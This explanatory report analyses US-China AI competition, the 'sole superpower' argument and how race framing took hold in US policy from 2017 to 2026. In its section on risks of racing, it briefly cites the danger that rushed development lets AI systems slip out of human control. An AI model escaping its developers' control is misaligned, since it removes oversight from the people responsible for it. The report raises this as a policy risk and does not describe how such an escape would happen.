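# The US-China AI race and the claim that losing it would make China the sole superpower

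## Background: the two countries, the technology and the words used

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in American politics and business describe the two countries' efforts as a race. The White House promises on its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that the United States will win the "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Some go further and argue that if China wins, it will become the only state able to impose its will worldwide.

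Race framing describes AI development in the United States and China as a single contest that one country will win and the other will lose. The sole-superpower argument adds the prediction that a Chinese win would make China the only superpower. Someone can accept the framing and reject the prediction, and both depend on words that people use loosely.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, it writes text and software, works through mathematics and carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model at the frontier two years ago would look ordinary today.

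To build one, a developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in enormous amounts of text and predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. People or automated checks then score the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

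Building and running AI systems takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and money. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. None of the three companies is Chinese, which is why the US government can hope to keep the best chips from China. Thousands of GPUs run together in a data centre, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city.

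According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. The essay also reports that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The American side of the race is therefore mostly a few companies spending investors' money.

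The phrase "technology stack" refers to the layers that make up an AI system: chips, cloud services, models and applications. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another.

### Why compute matters

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It gets attention because of scaling laws. As Segal explains, these describe how model performance rises at predictable rates as developers increase model size, data and compute.

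Each tenfold increase in compute usually cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage. If one such cut requires going from $10 million of compute to $100 million, the next requires going to $1 billion. Few organisations can keep multiplying their spending like this. Researchers have observed these patterns, called scaling laws, but nothing guarantees that they will continue. Better methods also get more out of the same chips, so the number of chips is only a rough guide to who will build the best model.

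A developer still needs compute after training a model, whether to serve it to millions of customers or to run thousands of copies on a research problem. Compute is also the easiest ingredient for a government to restrict, because advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, whereas research ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

### Who builds the leading models

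*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary in Fortune magazine, describes the AI field in late November 2026. Gul sees three American companies competing at the very top: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| | Companies that began with AI | Companies that began in another business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok) | Google (Gemini), Meta, Amazon, Nvidia |
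| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan, SenseTime, iFlytek | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi, Meituan |

The Chinese list is longer and includes companies with more unusual backgrounds. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan is a food delivery company. Gul argues that this spread is a strength, since one company's failure would not remove China from the field. Gul also cites Chinese models' high rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among AI models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rankings measure use, and a cheap model can be heavily used without being the most capable. According to Gul, most commentators still think China is behind and disagree over whether the gap should be measured in weeks or months.

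The leading American companies mostly keep their models proprietary, so customers can use them only through those companies' own services. Many Chinese developers instead publish open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights (the numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machines.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people can disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

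Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all mental work. This is a much higher standard than AGI, and a system that outperforms every human only in mathematics would not qualify. Segal writes that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but cautions that it "is not a given".

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing much of the research that produces its own successors, so that progress speeds up. A mild form is AI that writes some of its developer's code, and an extreme form would be AI that runs the whole research programme. Segal notes that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone behind them.

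Official US documents now use "superintelligence" in a much broader sense. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from the existing statute on artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. That definition would include an email spam filter. A federal statement about leading the world in "Super Intelligence" is therefore about AI in general. This report uses "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense.

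### Export controls

Export controls are rules that require companies to get a government licence before they sell certain goods or technology abroad. In the AI debate, the term refers to US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. President Joe Biden's administration introduced the broad controls on 7 October 2022. Before that, the Commerce Department had restricted sales of particular chips company by company.

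According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the 2022 rules limited China's ability to buy advanced chips, including some made outside the United States, and to make its own. They limited production by restricting sales of manufacturing equipment and the help that Americans could give to Chinese chip plants. A supplier to a Chinese-owned plant making the more advanced kinds of chip faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse the licence unless they saw a strong reason to grant it.

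Washington has since both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, ended the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips, and officials began judging each application on its merits. Chinese companies that could not legally buy top Nvidia processors could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In November officials responded with a 132-page rule that obliges chip exporters and data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,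 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saw an unusually high risk of diversion.

The controls have not stopped China from building competitive models. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, which it released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, and Gul reports that it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter by the end of that month. We can't tell from one release how much harder or more expensive the work was without Nvidia's hardware.

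### Superpowers, poles and zero-sum contests

A superpower is a state that can use military, economic and political power almost anywhere in the world. Japan is rich and North Korea has nuclear weapons, but neither is a superpower. During the Cold War the world was bipolar, meaning it had two superpowers, the United States and the Soviet Union. Most scholars describe the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 as unipolar, meaning there was only one, the United States.

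Segal calls the AI world "bipolar", which is a narrower claim than calling the whole world bipolar. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (how much work linked groups of GPUs can do), China had 15 per cent, and all other countries had about 10 per cent. Two countries can dominate a technology without being equals in it, and a lead in AI doesn't by itself make a country a superpower.

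A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses. If two people divide $100, every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Trade usually benefits both sides. If a bicycle is worth $50 to its owner and $90 to a neighbour, and the neighbour buys it for $70, each of them is $20 better off. Haggling over the price is zero-sum, but both gain from a sale at any price between $50 and $90. Relations between the United States and China include both kinds of interaction, so the claim that the whole relationship is zero-sum needs evidence.

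### Four kinds of rivalry

Talk of an "AI race" often runs together four different things.

Economic competition is rivalry between companies and countries over customers, investment and jobs. It has no set end, and both sides can grow richer during it. A technology race is a contest to reach a particular achievement first, as when the United States beat the Soviet Union to a crewed Moon landing. The term makes sense only if people can say what the achievement is. In an arms race, states build up weapons because each fears what the other is building. The AI version involves systems such as autonomous drones, target-selection software and cyberattack tools. A cold war is broader still: a long hostility that stops short of direct fighting but extends to trade, alliances and ideology.

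Officials have good reasons for finding commercial and military AI hard to separate. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a military planning system. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human-rights reasons for its 2022 controls on commercial chips, citing weapons of mass destruction, battlefield decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which Segal describes as speeding the flow of technologies like AI to its armed forces.

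Still, evidence about one kind of rivalry is often of little use in judging another. If a Chinese company wins cloud customers in Brazil, that is evidence about economic competition, but it is almost no help in predicting who would win a war over Taiwan.

### Who makes AI policy in Washington

No single body is in charge of US AI policy. The White House sets the direction, largely through executive orders, which bind federal agencies but cannot repeal laws passed by Congress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the main steps of Trump's second term, beginning when he removed Biden's AI policies and released the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for cutting "onerous regulations". In October 2026 Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence,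 Jay Clayton. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The administration is divided on AI, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

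The Commerce Department runs the export controls and houses the government's centre for AI testing and standards. The White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Energy Department owns the national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the department's task of joining these into one AI system for scientific research.

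Congress writes the statutes that the agencies rely on, including the 2018 law behind the export controls, but it has been slow to legislate on AI. In late September 2026, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned household electricity costs. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". Democrats did very well in those elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts more congressional investigation of AI companies in 2027.

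US states make their own laws and do not have to follow presidential orders that Congress has not backed. Giella reports that after Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". The states' power to regulate AI companies matters more than the dispute over the name, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

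## The argument that losing would make China the sole superpower

People who warn about losing the AI race seldom spell out the steps from a better Chinese model to a world under Chinese control. The three texts that come closest are an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, one by Dario Amodei from January 2025, and a policy paper Amodei's company, Anthropic, released in May 2026. All three call for the United States to stay ahead, but they predict different outcomes if it doesn't.

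### Aschenbrenner: a lead that beats nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay in which he says AGI could arrive as early as 2027. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would mean "complete dominance".

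Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, and set them to work on weapons. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a large technological lead means in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

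Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. If a century of technological progress took only a decade, each year of lead would be worth about ten years of technology, so the comparison with Iraq roughly works for a lead of two or three years. For a one-year lead to be as decisive, progress would have to be even faster. Aschenbrenner assumes this speed-up rather than measuring it, and he concedes that unknown frictions could slow progress.

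Unlike Iraq, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner responds that the leading country could destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI systems improve their successors fast enough.

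In 2024 he thought Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American labs, but he saw a clear path for China: "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought China could already make adequate chips, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also argued that American companies guarded their methods so poorly that Chinese spies could take them. He warned that a Chinese victory might be permanent, because a ruler with obedient robot soldiers and police would not have to fear a coup or an uprising.

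Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and allows that it might behave responsibly, but he wants the United States to plan for the bad case. He also has a financial stake in his forecast. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he later launched a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. His stake is a reason to check his reasoning closely, although someone who sincerely believed the forecast would probably make the same investments.

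### Amodei: two possible worlds

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in response to R1, a DeepSeek model that came close to the performance of American models at lower cost. He predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He was certain that American companies would have that many but didn't know whether Chinese companies would, and he thought this would determine what kind of world followed.

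If China can't get the chips, Amodei expects a unipolar world, at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies have such systems. AI can help build better AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If China does get the chips, he expects a bipolar world, but doubts it would stay balanced. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take "a commanding lead on the global stage" in much more than AI.

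In Amodei's account, China only has to match America in AI and then make better military use of it to become a danger to America. He never writes that China would become the sole superpower, and the only unipolar world he describes is an American one.

His two worlds also leave out other futures, such as one in which many countries have advanced AI, or one in which the two governments agree on limits. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* compared the choice to one between an American and a Chinese dystopia, and objected that there are other options.

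### Anthropic: two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most detailed of the three on policy. In its good scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, or training their own models on the American models' outputs. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing.

In the bad scenario, the balance of power shifts in China's favour. Washington leaves the gaps open, and Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer markets because they are cheap.

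Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the scenario they remain slightly behind. The company warns that the word "race" can give a "false impression that there is a finish line". It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while economies adjust. The same country could lead on some of these fronts while trailing on others.

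The paper is most persuasive when it gives a specific example. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the company argues, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. That would be a serious head start in hacking, but it would fall far short of making China the sole superpower.

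Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it wants to constrain. It also timed its paper deliberately. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

### Who says "sole superpower"

The claim is rarely made in those words. In the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns writes that the Chinese Communist Party seeks to "become the world's sole superpower". This describes the Party's aim. Durns adds that AI may give the military that uses it best a decisive advantage, but he doesn't explain how that advantage would end the United States' status as a superpower. *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026), a later article in the same publication,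 comes closer to a prediction, saying that winning would give Beijing the potential for "supplanting the U.S. as the global superpower".

Others have made similar claims. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column on politics and technology, summed up the common view in Washington as a choice between keeping America's lead and facing "a world dominated by communist China". Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese "global dominance" the greatest risk of AI. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects similarly sweeping remarks that Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made in September 2026. As early as 2017, Vladimir Putin predicted that the leading country in AI would become "the ruler of the world", according to The Week's *Will China win the race to become the AI superpower?*

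Some statements about the AI race sound similar but claim much less. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) quotes the investor Keith Rabois telling a Washington conference that the most successful player in AI will "dominate the economic future of the globe". Rabois was talking about economic power, and a country can fall behind economically without losing its army or its allies.

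### The six premises

Put together, the full argument needs six premises.

1. There is a race, and somebody can win it.
2. China is running in it and could win.
3. The winner's lead lasts.
4. A lasting lead in AI lets a country dominate all other states, including a nuclear-armed United States.
5. The contest is zero-sum.
6. Restraint at home, such as strict regulation, is what would lose the race.

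Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, gives a clear defence of premise 3. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column (Thiessen 2026), reports his comparison with the Cold War. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. But with recursive self-improvement, a country that falls behind might keep falling further behind however hard it worked.

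Premises 3 and 4 together amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz's analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being "merely much more powerful" than a rival isn't enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

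Premise 6 concerns American policy, and people who accept the rest of the argument disagree about it. Aschenbrenner complains that permits and environmental reviews delay American power plants, but he worries most about theft from American labs. Amodei and Anthropic worry most about China getting American chips. Anthropic even warns that a close race could make governments reluctant to require responsible AI development.

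Thiessen, by contrast, fears that Americans will panic and "hit the brakes". So people who insist that America must win can want opposite policies. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a national strategy proposed by the consultancy American Global Strategies, puts low regulation first in its list of ways to win. It also predicts that heavy-handed attempts to slow China will backfire, which, if correct, counts against Amodei's main proposal.

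### Three versions of the argument

In the strong version of the argument, which Aschenbrenner holds, the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the others. In the middle version, the balance of power shifts towards China but the United States remains a major power, as in Anthropic's bad scenario. Amodei's bipolar world also starts this way, but it ends with China in a "commanding lead", which is close to the strong version.

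The weak version of the argument is that China would set technical standards and win markets. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, in a passage quoted by The Hill, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said he measures American success by market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

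The three versions need different premises:

| Premise | Strong: the first to superintelligence rules | Middle: the balance of power tips | Weak: China sets standards and wins markets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Somebody can win | Needed, with superintelligence as the finish line | Not needed; a continuing contest is enough | Not needed; a measure such as market share is enough |
| 2. China could win | Needed | China only has to come close and adopt AI faster | China has to win customers, perhaps with second-best models |
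| 3. The lead lasts | Needed, at least until the leader can disarm its rivals | The advantage has to last some years | The advantage has to last while customers find it costly to switch |
| 4. The lead brings dominance | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 5. One side's gain is the other's loss | Follows from premise 4, as far as power is concerned | Needed for military power | True of market share, though the whole market can grow |
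| 6. Restraint would lose it | Needed only to argue for lighter regulation | Needed only to argue for lighter regulation | Needed only to argue for lighter regulation |

Some writers defend the weak version, which is the easiest to defend, and then draw the strong conclusion. The opinion column *China Could Win AI Fight*, for example, begins by claiming that China is competing to spread AI cheaply and efficiently rather than to build the best technology, and ends with Beijing holding "unprecedented global control". Selling AI to half the world would give China real influence, since it could threaten to cut off a service or shape what a chatbot tells its users. But control over other governments is a much bigger claim that needs something like premise 4, and low prices are not evidence for that premise.

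### Why a Chinese win could leave two superpowers

China would be the sole superpower only if it were a superpower and the United States no longer were. Winning the AI race would mostly affect the first condition. The United States projects power through aircraft carriers, overseas bases, alliances, the dollar and nuclear weapons, all of which would still exist the day after a Chinese lab released the world's best model.

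Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, told the Washington Examiner that whoever wins the AI race will have the strongest military and the strongest economy. If he is right and China wins, the United States would have the second-strongest of each. The Soviet Union was a superpower even though its economy was much smaller than America's throughout the Cold War.

Getting the bomb first did not settle the nuclear contest either. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. An earlier edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) uses this history to predict that both countries will have very advanced AI and that "there won't be one winner". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same comparison and says that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely,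 unless the first lab's advantage was immediately decisive.

America's four-year monopoly on the bomb didn't allow it to dictate terms to Moscow. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be different because its owner could disarm a nuclear rival without taking heavy losses. If he is right and China gets there first, America's arsenal would no longer protect it, and China could become the only superpower. If he is wrong, even a long Chinese lead would probably leave two superpowers, with China the stronger. That would still be a serious loss for the United States and for allies that depend on its protection.

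### How likely is the whole argument?

If the first five premises are each 70 per cent likely and are independent, so that learning one is true gives no information about the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. These probabilities are invented to show that an argument can be improbable even when each of its steps is likely.

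The 17 per cent is the chance that all five premises hold, not the chance that China will come to dominate the world, because premise 2 is only that China *could* win. If China had a one-in-three chance of winning when all five premises held, the chance of Chinese dominance by this route would be about 6 per cent. China could also become dominant by routes that don't use all five premises, such as Amodei's scenario of a tie followed by faster military use.

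A bigger problem is that the premises aren't independent, because rapid recursive self-improvement would make several of them true together. There would be something like a finish line, the leader would be hard to catch, and its weapons might outclass everyone else's. Aschenbrenner ties premise 2 to this as well, arguing that once both governments believe a few months' lead could be permanent, both will race, and treaties will be unstable because the reward for cheating is so large.

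A second invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a fast world, in which each premise is 95 per cent likely, and a 50 per cent chance of a slow one, in which each is 45 per cent likely. Each premise is still 70 per cent likely overall. But all five hold together 77 per cent of the time in the fast world and 2 per cent of the time in the slow one, an average of about 40 per cent. Most of the disagreement over the strong version is probably about which of these worlds we live in.

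Some evidence for premise 2 also weakens premise 3. Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones, which suggests that China could win but also shows that a follower can keep up. Anyone who expects China to come from behind has to explain why the United States couldn't then do the same. Brose's account of self-improving AI offers an explanation, but only if catching up remains possible until China takes the lead and then becomes impossible for the United States.

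Even a small chance of a very large loss can justify action. People insure their houses against fire for a similar reason, though most houses never burn down. Suppose Chinese domination counts as a loss of 1,000 points, and a policy that does 10 points of harm would cut the chance of it from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) would fall from 50 points to 30, and that gain of 20 points outweighs the harm.

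But the calculation must also include other large losses that a policy might make more likely. Mateusz lists three dangers of racing: both sides may cut corners and lose control of their AI, a country that expects to lose may attack first, and power at home may end up in very few hands. If the policy in the example also raised the chance of an equally bad AI accident from 3 per cent to 5 per cent, that would add 20 points of expected loss, cancelling the whole gain and leaving a net loss of 10 points.

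*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz cites, argues that the assumptions behind the race also imply that it is dangerous. A government that expects defeat to be permanent has a strong reason to rush or to strike first. So someone who becomes more confident in premises 3 and 4 should care more about staying ahead and also fear the race more.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and he wants a lead of about two years partly so the United States can slow down at critical moments. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later essay in which Amodei proposes pacing frontier development, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how large it would be, and how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination.

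## How the race idea took hold in Washington, 2017 to 2026

American politicians were warning about losing the lead in AI to China before China had published a plan to take it. In autumn 2016, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, told a Senate hearing that ceding leadership in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have grave implications for national security. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes that hearing and a complaint made in January 2026 by Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah. Moore said that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace", and he worried that members of Congress kept repeating it without a strategy.

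### A Chinese plan and an American alarm

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

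Some Americans called the plan a "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Many Americans took it as evidence that they had fallen behind, and within a year Washington had created NASA and approved new money for science education. People who make the comparison are therefore also hinting that the government should spend more. Unlike Sputnik, which was already in orbit, the 2017 plan described what the Chinese government said it hoped to achieve by 2030.

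Sam Altman of OpenAI was making a similar case in private. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch", though that is a single opinion, reported secondhand. Others later combined warnings about China with requests for public money, as Altman had.

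In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. He warned them that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if Congress restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

Defence contractors wanted a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, also cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The contractors may have caused some of that increase, but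 the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting the money.

### The commission and the chip controls

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, gave the argument official backing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission warned that the United States was underprepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders", and much of what it asked for would bring the industry business, though the export controls would cost American equipment makers sales.

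The Biden administration introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and had worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

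Transformer reports that the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. I would treat this with some caution because the Commerce Department issued the rules nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Transformer also reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after that release.

The officials also had reasons that didn't depend on AGI. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Biden's national security adviser says one of his starting premises in 2021 was that China was determined to surpass the United States. His "small yard, high fence" policy was to strongly protect a small number of critical technologies, and advanced chips would have been an obvious choice even if nobody had expected AGI. Chhabra (2025), who had by then joined Anthropic, similarly told the Senate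 that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and supply chains. AGI was probably one motive among several in 2022 and a more important one later.

After ChatGPT's release, the beliefs spread among the officials working on AI that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call these beliefs the "dominance doctrine". They point out that it also requires the winner to be able to control its own superintelligence, which many AI researchers doubt.

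Research groups helped bring these ideas to the government. Transformer names CSET, the RAND Corporation and a think tank associated with Schmidt. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer discloses this, and its account is somewhat more credible because it criticises policies that its funder helped to shape.

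In 2024 people began making Altman's nuclear comparison in public. In March the investor Marc Andreessen likened AGI to the atomic bomb, according to Fortune (2024). He worried that American labs were poorly protected and that China would steal their AI, as Soviet spies had stolen bomb designs from Los Alamos. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner in June brought the idea of a government superintelligence project into the mainstream. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended an American "Manhattan Project for AGI". Altman had warned in 2017 that China had such a project.

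### January 2025

On 18 January 2025, two days before Biden left office, Axios described its private conversations with his senior officials. It reported that they had some concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but that they meant every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" and "basically" said nothing else mattered. The quoted words are the reporters' descriptions of unrecorded conversations. In an on-the-record interview in the same article, Sullivan expressed broader concerns. He warned of lethal weapons in many more hands, job losses and a flood of misinformation, dangers that would mostly exist without China. He also wanted Trump to try working with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI.

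A few days before Trump's inauguration, Altman told him in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to The Japan Times (2025), which cited three people familiar with the call.

On 20 January Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, DeepSeek released its R1 model. On 21 January Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. The advertisement was almost certainly not a response to R1, which had been out for only one day.

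DeepSeek's strong results at low cost shocked Silicon Valley and Wall Street, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). Earlier warnings about China had relied heavily on plans, budgets and forecasts, whereas anyone could download and test DeepSeek's R1 model.

People drew opposite lessons from R1. Amodei used it to argue for tighter chip controls. According to Transformer, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 was good evidence that Chinese labs were close behind, but it gave little support to Sacks's claim about the order, because American labs had stayed ahead during the 15 months the order was in force.

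### Trump makes the race official policy

At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump said of the race, "I'm here today to declare that America is going to win it." Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reported the speech and said the contest had no clear prize or finish line.

Trump kept the idea of a race with China but changed the reason for it. The race had been so urgent under Biden because his officials feared that China would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad rather than withhold them.

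The new policy also affected the debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

Members of both parties in Congress used the race to argue for policies they already wanted. Roll Call quotes Andy Barr, a Republican from coal-producing Kentucky, who said China's new coal plants had put America "on the precipice of losing" and called for more American coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the race when he attacked Trump for letting China buy some American chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real" but that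 people use it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

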